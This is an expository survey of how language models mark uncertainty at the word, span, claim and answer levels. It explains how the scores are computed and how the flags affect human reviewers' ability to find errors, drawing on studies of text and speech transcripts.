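# Marking doubtful words or rating the whole answer: how the level of an uncertainty signal affects human review of language model output

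## The levels at which a model can signal doubt, and how its effect on reviewers is measured

An uncertainty signal is a mark, score or phrase that accompanies a language model's output and indicates that some of it may be wrong. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so the people who use their text often have to review it. For example, editors correct machine translations, and programmers go through suggested code before running it. Few reviewers have time to check everything, so designers add uncertainty signals to help them decide where to look.

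A model can signal doubt about a word, a phrase, a statement or a whole answer. Developers have built signals at each of these levels, but few experiments have compared them on the same task. It is therefore still hard to say which level reviewers act on, or whether a signal at any level helps them catch more errors than they would unaided.

### One wrong date at four levels

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, give the example of a model that writes "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." Only the year is wrong, since Curie won the physics prize in 1903. The table shows how doubt about this sentence might look at each level. The span and answer scores come from *SpanUQ* and run from 0 (confident) to 1 (uncertain). The claim ratings are invented.

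| Level | What it covers | Signal on the Curie sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The unit of text a model produces at each step, usually a word or part of a word | A strong mark on "1901" and a fainter one on "physicist" |
| Span | A run of consecutive words marked as one unit | "Polish physicist" 0.08; "the Nobel Prize" 0.12; "1901" 0.81 |
| Claim | A single statement that can be true or false by itself | "Curie was a Polish physicist": high confidence. "Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1901": low confidence |
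| Answer | The whole output | 0.52 |

Token marks let a reviewer go straight to the year. But they also mark "physicist", which is correct and gets a moderate score only because other words could easily have replaced it. The reviewer can't tell from the screen whether a mark reflects doubt about a fact or doubt about wording.

The span flag removes that noise. A reviewer learns that the year is in doubt and the prize is not, though not what the right year is. With a fuller date even the location becomes vague: as *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) points out, "probably March 10, 1879" leaves open whether the day, the month or the year is doubtful. (The remedy proposed there is to train the model to answer only as precisely as its confidence allows.)

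Where a span begins and ends is also partly a matter of choice. In a competition on marking false stretches of model output, *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) found that human annotators marked noticeably different spans even when they agreed on the facts. The competition scored entries by overlap, which *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) defines as the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "1901" and the system marks "in 1901", the overlap is 4 characters out of 7, or 0.57, although both marks would help a reviewer equally.

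A claim differs from a span, although the two often coincide. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text against patients' health records, defines an atomic claim as a phrase or sentence that makes a single assertion, with a subject, a predicate and an object. By that definition "1901" is a span but not a claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) likewise allows each claim at most one independently verifiable assertion, so one sentence may yield several claims. Marking a claim gives the reviewer a statement to look up but shows less precisely where the problem lies, since doubt about "Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1901" might concern the person, the prize or the year. Labels on whole sentences have the same weakness. A participant in the *U-Lens* study (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) complained: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?"

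The single score of 0.52 averages right and wrong content, so it may help a reviewer decide whether to check the answer at all, but it doesn't show where to start. Its one advantage over the finer signals is that it can reflect an omission. If an answer about Curie's prizes left out the second one, in chemistry, there would be no word to underline for the missing prize.

Some doubts don't fit neatly into any of the four levels. When Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in long model answers, they marked words, sentences and whole passages, as well as relations between statements. One text put an observation in 1054 and then described a first detection in 1968, and the combination bothered the reader. Participants also hesitated over how much text to mark. Zhang and colleagues maintain that users need doubt signaled at the level of spans, but their experiments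 test the quality of the scores, not what reviewers do with them.

### Level, form and source

The level of a signal is how much text it covers. Its form is how it appears, such as a colour, an underline, a number, a bar or a warning sentence. Its source is where the estimate of doubt comes from. One source is the generation probability, which is the probability the model gave a token when producing it. Another is verbalized confidence, which the model states in words or as a number when asked. A third is an external checker that compares the output with documents or other evidence.

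In principle, a designer can vary each of these alone. For example, a program can colour single words by their generation probabilities, or average the probabilities over an answer and print one percentage. But studies that compare levels tend to change everything together. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed one group a bar with the model's stated confidence in the whole answer, another a diagram with its stated confidence for each reasoning step, and a third a heatmap of generation probabilities. They regard this as a real-world constraint, because each level has its own customary methods and displays. That is a fair defence of the design, but a difference between the groups still cannot be attributed to level alone.

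In a second study, Mei and colleagues came closer to holding the source of the marks fixed. The same scoring model produced the sentence labels in their comparison condition and the word, sentence and passage marks in their own system, U-Lens. But U-Lens also ranked its marks, explained each one and suggested what to do about it, so its results cannot be attributed to finer marking either.

### Thresholds, precision and recall

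Most methods produce a continuous score, so someone has to choose thresholds to turn it into visible marks. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing language models, sorts tokens into five colours by generation probability. Tokens at 0.8 or above are dark green, those from 0.6 to 0.8 are light green, and three other colours cover the lower probabilities. A token at 0.79 and one at 0.81 therefore look different to the reader, although their probabilities are almost the same.

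Two figures describe how well flags match errors. Flag precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, and flag recall is the share of real errors that carry a flag. Suppose a document has 200 spans, of which 20 are wrong, and a system flags every span whose doubt score passes the threshold. The counts are invented:

| Threshold | Spans flagged | Real errors among them | Flag precision | Flag recall | Unflagged errors |
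|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 40% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 14 | 50% | 70% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 90% | 2 |

Lowering the threshold raises recall but lowers precision. At 0.2, the reviewer has to check 72 correct spans to find 18 errors, and may well stop taking the flags seriously. At 0.8, nearly every flag is worth checking, but most of the errors are not flagged.

How much the unflagged errors matter depends on whether the reviewer also checks the unflagged text. Someone who checks only the flags can't catch a larger share of errors than the flag recall. At the middle threshold that limit is 70%, or 14 of the 20 errors, so a careful reader who would have found 15 without help does worse by checking only the flags. Some reviewers do seem to neglect unflagged text. One participant in the U-Lens study said of an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that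 sentence", and another admitted to not reading unmarked content very carefully.

Precision and recall figures from different levels are not comparable. If a system flags the whole Curie sentence, in which one of the 13 words is wrong, its precision is 100% when counted by sentences but about 8% when counted by words. Recall based on a count of wrong words also leaves out omissions, so a system can have perfect recall while important content is missing from the text.

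### What studies of reviewers measure

Flag precision and recall describe only the system. To find out whether a signal helps reviewers, researchers have to observe them, and studies have measured several outcomes.

The error detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer catches. It is the most direct measure of a signal's effect on review, but the researcher needs a complete list of the errors beforehand, either by planting them or by having experts mark them. The rate is also not enough on its own, because a reviewer who rewrites everything will catch every error but damage much of the correct text. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore counts true statements changed as well as errors corrected.

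Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's. It is meaningful only when measured separately for the model's right and wrong answers, because a combined rate does not distinguish desirable agreement from over-reliance, which is agreement with a wrong answer.

Other measures concern reviewers' effort. Review time can fall because reviewers found the errors faster or because they stopped looking. Edit counts include corrections, changes made for taste and newly introduced mistakes. Outside checking covers the links people open and the searches they run, which Villavicencio and colleagues measured using interaction logs and participants' own reports. Many studies also ask people how confident they felt and whether they liked the display.

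Reviewers' agreement with a model and their preference for a tool do not show whether they detect more errors. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading individual words raised agreement with the model but did not improve accuracy. In the U-Lens study, 18 people each checked one long answer with sentence labels and another with the full system. They rated the full system's support at 5.69 out of 7, against 3.08 for the labels. With the full system they also finished sooner, in about 22 minutes instead of 29, and used fewer of their five checks on content that was not wrong (0.13 on average, against 1.75). They correctly judged whether the checked items were right 72.5% of the time with the full system and 62.5% with the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, a real gain of ten points could easily fail to reach significance.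 Even a clear gain on the checked items would not show how many errors remained in the parts nobody checked.

### Sensitivity and bias

An uncertainty signal can make a reviewer better at telling right output from wrong, or it can make them more or less willing to accept output whether or not it is right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates these two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for errors in the output of AI systems.

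Let H be the share of right outputs that a reviewer accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Sensitivity and bias are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell right from wrong output at all. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance and a positive c a leaning towards rejection. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with H = 0.9332 and F = 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, which gives d′ = 2.00 and c = −0.50. A reviewer with those figures discriminates well, leans towards acceptance, and lets through 31% of the wrong outputs.

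Four invented conditions show why the separation matters:

| Condition | H | F | Errors caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 84% | 50% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Reassuring signal | 93% | 69% | 31% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Alarming signal | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Informative signal | 84% | 31% | 69% | 1.49 | −0.25 |

If half the outputs are correct, the reassuring signal raises overall agreement from 67% to 81%, but reviewers catch fewer errors than with no signal. With the alarming signal, reviewers catch as many errors as with the informative one, but only because they reject more outputs overall, including 31% of the correct ones. So the error detection rate can also be misleading on its own. Stanislaw and Todorov note that, in general, hit rates and the proportion of correct responses both mix sensitivity with bias.

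More suspicion is still sometimes worthwhile. The best setting of the criterion c depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless change, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the same formulas to ten datasets in which people received AI advice on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, people adopted the advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Put into the formulas, those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a reluctance to change one's mind. The rates exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they are not comparable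 with rates from studies that count all outputs. The advice was also a verdict on a case rather than a text to proofread.

Some researchers reverse the coding and count a caught error as a hit. The new hit rate is 1 − F and the new false-alarm rate is 1 − H. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reader has to check the coding before comparing bias across studies.

The formulas also assume that the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, which accept-or-reject data cannot confirm. They also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Such rates occur often in review studies, where one text may contain only a few errors. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items, so a reviewer who accepts none of four wrong statements gets an F of 0.5/5, or 10%, instead of zero.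 With only four errors, the correction itself changes the result considerably, and a reliable d′ requires many more errors than a single short text contains.

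## How a doubt score is computed for a word, a span, a claim and an answer

Flags can help a reviewer only if the scores behind them separate wrong content from right. Researchers usually report how well a score does this as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

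Although an AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it depends on which items the researchers pool. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, distinguish comparisons across many outputs from comparisons within one. A score can have a high AUROC across outputs just because it is higher for hard questions than for easy ones, and still fail to identify the bad line in any single output. A reviewer checking one document needs a score that distinguishes the bad lines from the good ones in that document.

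### Tokens: probability and entropy

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, so the simplest doubt score, the generation probability, comes free with the text. In symbols, it is P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎), where xᵢ is the chosen token and x₍<ᵢ₎ is all the text before it. Some methods convert it to surprisal, which Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, define alongside entropy:

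surprisal = −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

entropy = −Σ P(w | x₍<ᵢ₎) log₂ P(w | x₍<ᵢ₎), summed over every token w in the vocabulary

Surprisal depends only on the probability of the token the model generated, while entropy also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out.

Neither formula takes account of what the alternatives mean. Suppose a model is writing about Marie Curie and reaches two blanks with the following invented probabilities:

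| Probability | "Her father was a …" | "She won the Nobel Prize in …" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (chosen) | teacher | 1901 |
| 0.35 | schoolteacher | 1903 |
| 0.20 | Polish | Physics |
| 0.05 | lawyer | 1911 |

In both columns the chosen word has a probability of 0.40, a surprisal of 1.3 bits and an entropy of 1.7 bits, so any display based on these numbers would mark "teacher" and "1901" equally strongly. But replacing "teacher" with "schoolteacher" would leave the meaning nearly the same, while replacing "1901" with "1903" would change it.

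Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, identify three causes for probability being spread over several possible next words. The words may take the sentence to different topics (a year or "Physics", for example), express the same fact differently, or state rival facts. Only rival facts suggest an error, but the raw scores combine all three causes.

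Token scores work best when the answer is short. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested entropy on Llama-3.3-70B. It detected wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.84, but the AUROC was only 0.71 for invented names, dates and other entities in long answers, and 0.65 in long medical answers. One likely reason is that a short answer contains little except the fact in question, whereas a long one can be worded and ordered in many ways. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang and colleagues tested entropy averaged over spans on five open models and found even lower figures, between 0.57 and 0.60.

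Those experiments relied on language models to label what was true, and such labels contain mistakes. Amit and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence scores often failed to separate correct matrix entries from wrong ones, although they did better on whole lines. When models reasoned before answering, their accuracy went up but their confidence became a worse guide to which parts were wrong, so better models don't necessarily produce better token marks.

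### Spans: combining tokens or reading internal states

A program can score a span by combining the scores of its tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and averaging their scores with the lower scores of the surrounding tokens would understate the doubt. Obeso and colleagues therefore give each span the highest score of any token inside it.

They also replaced the token probabilities with something more informative. As a model writes, its network computes a long list of numbers for each token, known as a hidden state. Obeso and colleagues trained a small detector, or probe, to turn each hidden state hᵢ into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity:

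pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To create the training labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers, search the web for each one and record whether it found support. The trained probe runs without web search while the model is writing and can flag a name as soon as it appears.

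On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A stronger version, which adds a few trainable weights to the model itself, reached 0.90 and caught 72% of the invented entities while flagging 10% of the real ones. In a document with 100 entities, 10 of them invented, this version would flag about 7 of the invented entities and 9 real ones, so only about 44% of its flags would be correct. Labelling errors also limit what can be concluded from these scores. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities.

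Entity detectors are also poorly suited to catching false relations between real entities. For example, a sentence that credits Marie Curie with discovering penicillin contains a real person and a real drug, but the connection it makes between them is false.

SpanUQ, a detector built by Zhang and colleagues, both finds and scores spans, which are stretches of text that each convey one unit of meaning. It averages the hidden states from three of the language model's layers and passes them to a small network with 32 slots. Each slot searches for one span and returns its start, end and uncertainty. Spans from different slots can overlap, which is useful because one word often belongs to several statements.

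To train it, Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 further answers to each prompt. A language model then judged whether each of these supported a given span, contradicted it or left the matter out. The target score for the span was

u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If 12 of the 20 answers contradicted "1901", 3 supported it and 5 mentioned no year, u would be 12/15, or 0.80. Once trained, the detector estimates u from a single answer, without sampling more.

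SpanUQ's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.94 on the five models. However, the detector was tested against the same kind of label it was trained on, which measures disagreement among samples, not truth. If all 20 samples repeat the same mistake, that mistake gets a label of zero. In a better test, five human annotators judged 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B and found 18.6% of them wrong. When Zhang and colleagues set aside the fifth of the spans with the highest doubt scores, the error rate in the rest fell to 10.5%. The table converts that result, and the matching ones for other scores, into flags on 1,000 spans containing 186 errors.

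| Score used to flag 200 of 1,000 spans | Errors flagged | Flag precision | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 102 | 51% | 55% |
| Token entropy | 64 | 32% | 35% |
| Agreement across samples, one score per answer | 57 | 29% | 31% |
| Verbalized confidence, one score per answer | 55 | 27% | 29% |
| Random choice | 37 | 19% | 20% |

Half of SpanUQ's flags fall on real errors, a large improvement on token entropy, but 84 errors remain unflagged. The two answer-level scores had to give every span in an answer the same value, so they couldn't locate errors within it. Their poor results mainly reflect this limitation and are weaker evidence of how well they judge whole answers.

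### Claims: splitting, filtering and comparing

To score claims, a program first has to extract them from the answer, usually by having a language model rewrite it as a list of short statements. The Curie sentence might become "Curie was Polish", "Curie was a physicist", "Curie won the Nobel Prize" and "Curie won the prize in 1901". Rewriting breaks the link to the original words, so the program must match each claim back to the text before it can use token probabilities or highlight words. Fadeeva and colleagues found that this matching failed for about 5% of the claims from one model. Their display also leaves a word unmarked if it belongs to both a reliable claim and an unreliable one. In the Curie sentence, that rule would leave "Curie" unmarked and mark "1901".

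Fadeeva and colleagues devised claim-conditioned probability to filter out doubt about wording and about topic. For each word, the method takes the ten likeliest alternatives and substitutes them one at a time. A small entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, then compares each new version with the original. The score for the word is

CCP = Σ P(alternatives that imply the original) / Σ P(alternatives that imply or contradict it)

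Both sums include the chosen word and leave out alternatives that neither imply nor contradict the original. For the two blanks above, "teacher" scores (0.40 + 0.35) / 0.80, or 0.94, and "1901" scores 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" scored as 1.

In the original tests on biographies written by Mistral 7B, the method had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for a plain product of probabilities. With GPT-3.5 it reached only 0.58, perhaps partly because OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per token at the time.

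A different approach needs no probabilities. The program asks the model the same question several more times and checks how many of the new answers back up each claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many versions of this idea. The simplest was as good as the more elaborate ones, or nearly so:

confidence in claim s = (1/m) Σ P(answer yⱼ implies s), summed over the m extra answers

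This score had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 for claims in biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 for claims about science and geography, with ten extra answers from each of five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Using more than five extra answers brought negligible gain. Comparable scores for whole sentences had a lower AUROC for every model and dataset, probably because a sentence often mixes true and false claims.

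Some methods instead turn each claim into a question and ask the model that question repeatedly. These methods did badly, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues explain why with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so repeated answers to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" can differ and all be true. A question narrow enough to have only one answer, such as whether Ryan was an actor, reveals that answer.

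Agreement scores are better for ranking claims than for estimating the probability that a claim is true. In most cases the average gap between a score and the observed share of true claims was more than 10 percentage points. A tool can reasonably use these scores to decide which claims to flag, but it shouldn't show them as percentages without correcting them first.

### Removing weak claims under a guarantee

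Flagging a doubtful claim leaves the decision to the reviewer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting weak claims automatically, with a statistical limit on how often a false one survives. Their method applies conformal prediction, a general technique for turning scores into guarantees:

1. People label every claim in n sample answers as true or false.
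2. A scoring method gives each claim a confidence. Mohri and Hashimoto counted how many of five extra answers contained the claim.
3. For each sample answer, the developer notes the cutoff that would have removed every false claim. It lies just above the score of the most confident false one.
4. The developer sorts the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated failure rate. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

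With 49 sample answers and a tolerated failure rate of 20%, the developer uses the 40th-lowest cutoff. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the samples, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions around the samples' cutoffs. It is therefore no higher than the one the developer chose in 40 cases out of 50, and in those cases every claim left in the answer is true.

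For biographies written by GPT-4, the method raised the share of answers with no false claims from under a third to about 80% by removing about half of the claims. The guarantee holds on average over prompts like those in the sample, but not for a particular prompt or for a topic the sample didn't cover. An answer with every claim deleted also counts as correct. Deletion is even riskier in a chain of reasoning, because the remaining steps may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) modifies the method so that the remaining claims must also be coherent as a whole.

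Deleting low-scoring claims from the output of newer models also removes many true ones. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 1,000 claims, this deletes about 230 false ones and 270 true ones. A reviewer who saw those claims flagged instead could have kept the 270 true ones, but deletion leaves no sign of where claims were removed.

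### Answers: one score for everything

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.36 and one of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.00004. Length normalization removes this effect by averaging the logarithms:

length-normalized probability = exp[(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)]

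Both answers now score 0.95. How well this score tracks truth seems to vary greatly by model. Bouchard and colleagues measured its correlation with the share of true claims across biographies. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but 0.03 for both Gemini 2.5 models, so the score is nearly useless for those two.

Normalization also does nothing about wording. An answer can have a low probability simply because there are many ways to phrase it. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deals with this by measuring how much the meaning varies. The method samples about ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

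SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups of meaning c

P(c) can be computed from the probabilities of the answers or, in a discrete version, from a count of them. Suppose a model is asked ten times when Curie won the physics prize. If six answers give 1903, three give 1911 and one gives 1901, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten give the same year, even in different words, the entropy is zero, whether that year is 1903, which is correct, or 1901. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect errors that change from one sample to the next, and they state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

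The grouping can go wrong too. In one of their examples, some samples dated the launch of a broadcaster's digital service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and treated a correct answer as doubtful.

Later tests broadly support comparing samples, at least for short answers. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a measure of agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.80 on one set of questions, against 0.62 for the answer's probability, though the model was very small. For short trivia answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored slightly lower than token entropy, at 0.81 against 0.84. The score for semantic entropy fell to 0.71 when it was adapted to entities in long answers.

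Samples may also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both reasonable answers. They tested six scores, including semantic entropy, and found that all predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. A reviewer can't tell from a high score whether the model lacks the answer or the question has more than one.

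Verbalized confidence is the easiest score to obtain, since the program only has to ask the model for it. A similar score, P(True), is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its answer is true. Both did poorly in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60 on the five models. With P(True), the model answered "True" for 93.8% of claims, so the score did little to separate correct claims from incorrect ones. Bouchard and colleagues found that even when confidence was stated for each claim separately, it predicted errors less well than agreement across samples.

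### Ten claims and one number

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, of which nine have a 0.97 chance of being true and the tenth has a 0.40 chance. A designer who wants one number for the answer can average them:

(9 × 0.97 + 0.40) / 10 ≈ 0.91

or multiply them:

0.97⁹ × 0.40 ≈ 0.30

Averaging the probabilities of the ten claims gives the share of them expected to be true. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all ten are true, if the claims are independent. Both calculations are correct, so the same answer could be shown with 91% or 30% confidence. The average suits a reader who wants the gist, while the product is more useful to someone about to sign the document.

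A reviewer can't tell from either number which claim is weak. Ten claims at 0.91 each would give the same average, and ten at about 0.89 would give the same product, although no claim in those answers stands out. About 70% of answers like this one contain an error, and in 86% of those the tenth claim is false. A reviewer who knew to check that claim, and corrected it if necessary, would raise the chance of an error-free answer from 0.30 to 0.76 without checking any others.

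Independence is also a strong assumption. If a model has confused two people with the same name, many of its claims will be wrong together. Without the assumption, the chance that all ten claims are true could be anything from 0.13 to 0.40. Amit and colleagues corrupted parts of model outputs and found that the errors spread to later parts, so claims in a real answer are probably far from independent.

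A designer could also report the lowest claim score, 0.40, which signals a weak claim without identifying it. Bouchard and colleagues found that the average claim score correlated best with answer accuracy, and that using the minimum instead lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17. But they defined an answer's accuracy as the average over its claims, which favours averaging. They suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

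### Cost, access and accuracy

| Level | Score | Extra computing | What the model must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Probability or entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities, including those of the alternatives for entropy |
| Span | SpanUQ | Under 3% more time, after training a detector for each model | Hidden states |
| Claim | Claim-conditioned probability | 3–8% more time, plus splitting and matching | Probabilities of about ten alternatives per token |
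| Claim | Agreement across samples | Five to ten more answers, plus splitting and comparing | Text only |
| Answer | Length-normalized probability | Almost none | Probabilities of the chosen tokens |
| Answer | Semantic entropy | About ten more answers, plus grouping | Text only, in the discrete version |
| Answer | Verbalized confidence | One short request | Text only |

The number of comparisons can grow quickly at the claim level. The answers that Bouchard and colleagues studied had about 25 claims each, so checking every claim in an answer against ten extra answers took about 250 comparisons. They left out a method that also splits the extra answers into claims and compares claim with claim, because it would have taken about 6,250 comparisons.

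Scores that need only text work with any commercial model that accepts repeated questions, but access to token probabilities depends on the provider. GPT-4 did not return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, though OpenAI added them later. Bouchard and colleagues could get them for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 but not from the service they used for Llama 4, even though Meta has released that model's weights. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a provider can change what it returns with each release, so a designer who plans to use token marks has to check the current interface.

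Hidden states are normally available only to people who run a model themselves. Others may still be able to use a probe, because a probe on one model can read text that another model wrote. When Obeso and colleagues ran the text of one open model through another that carried a probe, the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. But probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, so a small open model may not be good at checking a leading commercial one.

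Finer scores are sometimes more accurate than coarser ones and sometimes less. Bouchard and colleagues found that claims were easier to score than sentences, whereas Amit and colleagues found that whole lines were easier than the entries within them. These results don't conflict, because the methods and materials differ. Bouchard and colleagues scored factual prose by agreement across samples, while Amit and colleagues mainly used token probabilities on tasks such as matrix multiplication. Accuracy at a given level depends on the scoring method and the kind of text, so a result for claims in biographies is weak evidence about single tokens in code.

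## Transcription: underlining the words a recognizer is unsure of

Researchers were testing transcripts that marked doubtful words by 2001, two decades before chatbots became common. Speech recognizers suit such tests because they have long given each word a confidence score. Recent ones, such as OpenAI's Whisper, also write a transcript token by token, much as a language model writes an answer. Errors are easy to count because each word either matches the recording or doesn't. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, added and missing words divided by the number of words spoken.

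*Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?* (Endo, Ward and Terada, 2002) describes an early proposal for an editor that highlights suspect words and has a command for jumping to the next one. Simple experiments gave encouraging results. But a user who jumps between highlighted words doesn't read the text in between, where recognizers also make mistakes.

### An underline in shades of red

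In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) measured how well people find errors, separately from how quickly they fix them. Sixteen people from a university campus each dictated 40 passages of about 20 words, half with underlining and half without. After each passage, the program hid the original and displayed the recognizer's version, which had a word error rate of 8.5%. Participants clicked on every error they noticed. The program had the original text, so it fixed each clicked error at once. It left correct words unchanged but logged any clicks on them as mistakes.

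In the underlining condition, doubtful words had a red underline whose colour grew stronger as the recognizer's confidence fell. Above a confidence of 0.9, the line was too pale to notice, so the table counts errors in those words as unflagged. The column for the condition without underlining covers errors in the same two confidence bands and indicates how easy they were to find unmarked.

| Errors found | Without underlining | With underlining | Difference | p |
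|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% | +3 points | .388 |
| Flagged (confidence of 0.9 or below) | 81% | 92% | +11 points | .001 |
| Unflagged (confidence above 0.9) | 82% | 71% | −11 points | .085 |

Underlining made no clear difference overall, apparently because a gain on flagged errors was partly cancelled out by a loss on unflagged ones. People took 9.7 seconds per passage with underlining and 9.0 without, and made an average of 4.1 mistaken clicks with it and 5.4 without, but neither difference was significant. Since mistaken clicks didn't increase, people weren't simply clicking on everything red.

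The evidence for the loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain. The study had only 16 participants, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 2. The participants had also read and spoken each passage moments earlier. An editor working on a stranger's interview has no such memory and might depend on the underlines more.

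Vertanen and Kristensson also found a way to flag omissions. Their recognizer divided the recording into time slots and listed rival words for each slot, with probabilities adding up to 1. One of the rivals could be that nobody had said anything. If that option won, the transcript had no word at that point, but the slot still had a confidence score c. The program displayed an underlined gap there, with a width in pixels of

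w = 1 + 15(1 − c)

The gap is 2.5 pixels wide at a confidence of 0.9 and 11.5 pixels wide at 0.3, so likelier omissions are easier to click. The method depends on a recording with a timeline, and a summary that leaves something out has no comparable place to mark.

### When flags do more good than harm

These results suggest a simple rule for deciding whether flags are worth showing. Let r be the flag recall, g the gain in detection on flagged errors and l the loss on unflagged ones. The net change in the error detection rate is

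r·g − (1 − r)·l

which is positive only if

r > l / (g + l)

Given the 11-point gain and 11-point loss in the table, flags help only if they cover more than half of the errors. This threshold is calculated from Vertanen and Kristensson's means, and they did not test it.

Their other figures allow a rough check of the formula. If those figures are shares of all words, 3.4% of words were unflagged errors and 7.7% were correct words that were flagged. Since 8.5% of words were wrong, the flags covered about 60% of errors, and about 40% of flagged words were wrong. At a recall of 0.6, the formula predicts a net gain of 2.2 points, close to the 3 points they measured.

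The threshold of one half is uncertain because the size of the loss is uncertain. If the gain stays at 11 points, the break-even recall is 0.31 for a true loss of 5 points and 0.69 for a loss of 24 points, which is at the edge of the confidence interval.

The threshold is even higher for someone who checks only the flagged words. The flags' recall must then exceed the share of errors the person would have found unaided, which was 81% in this experiment.

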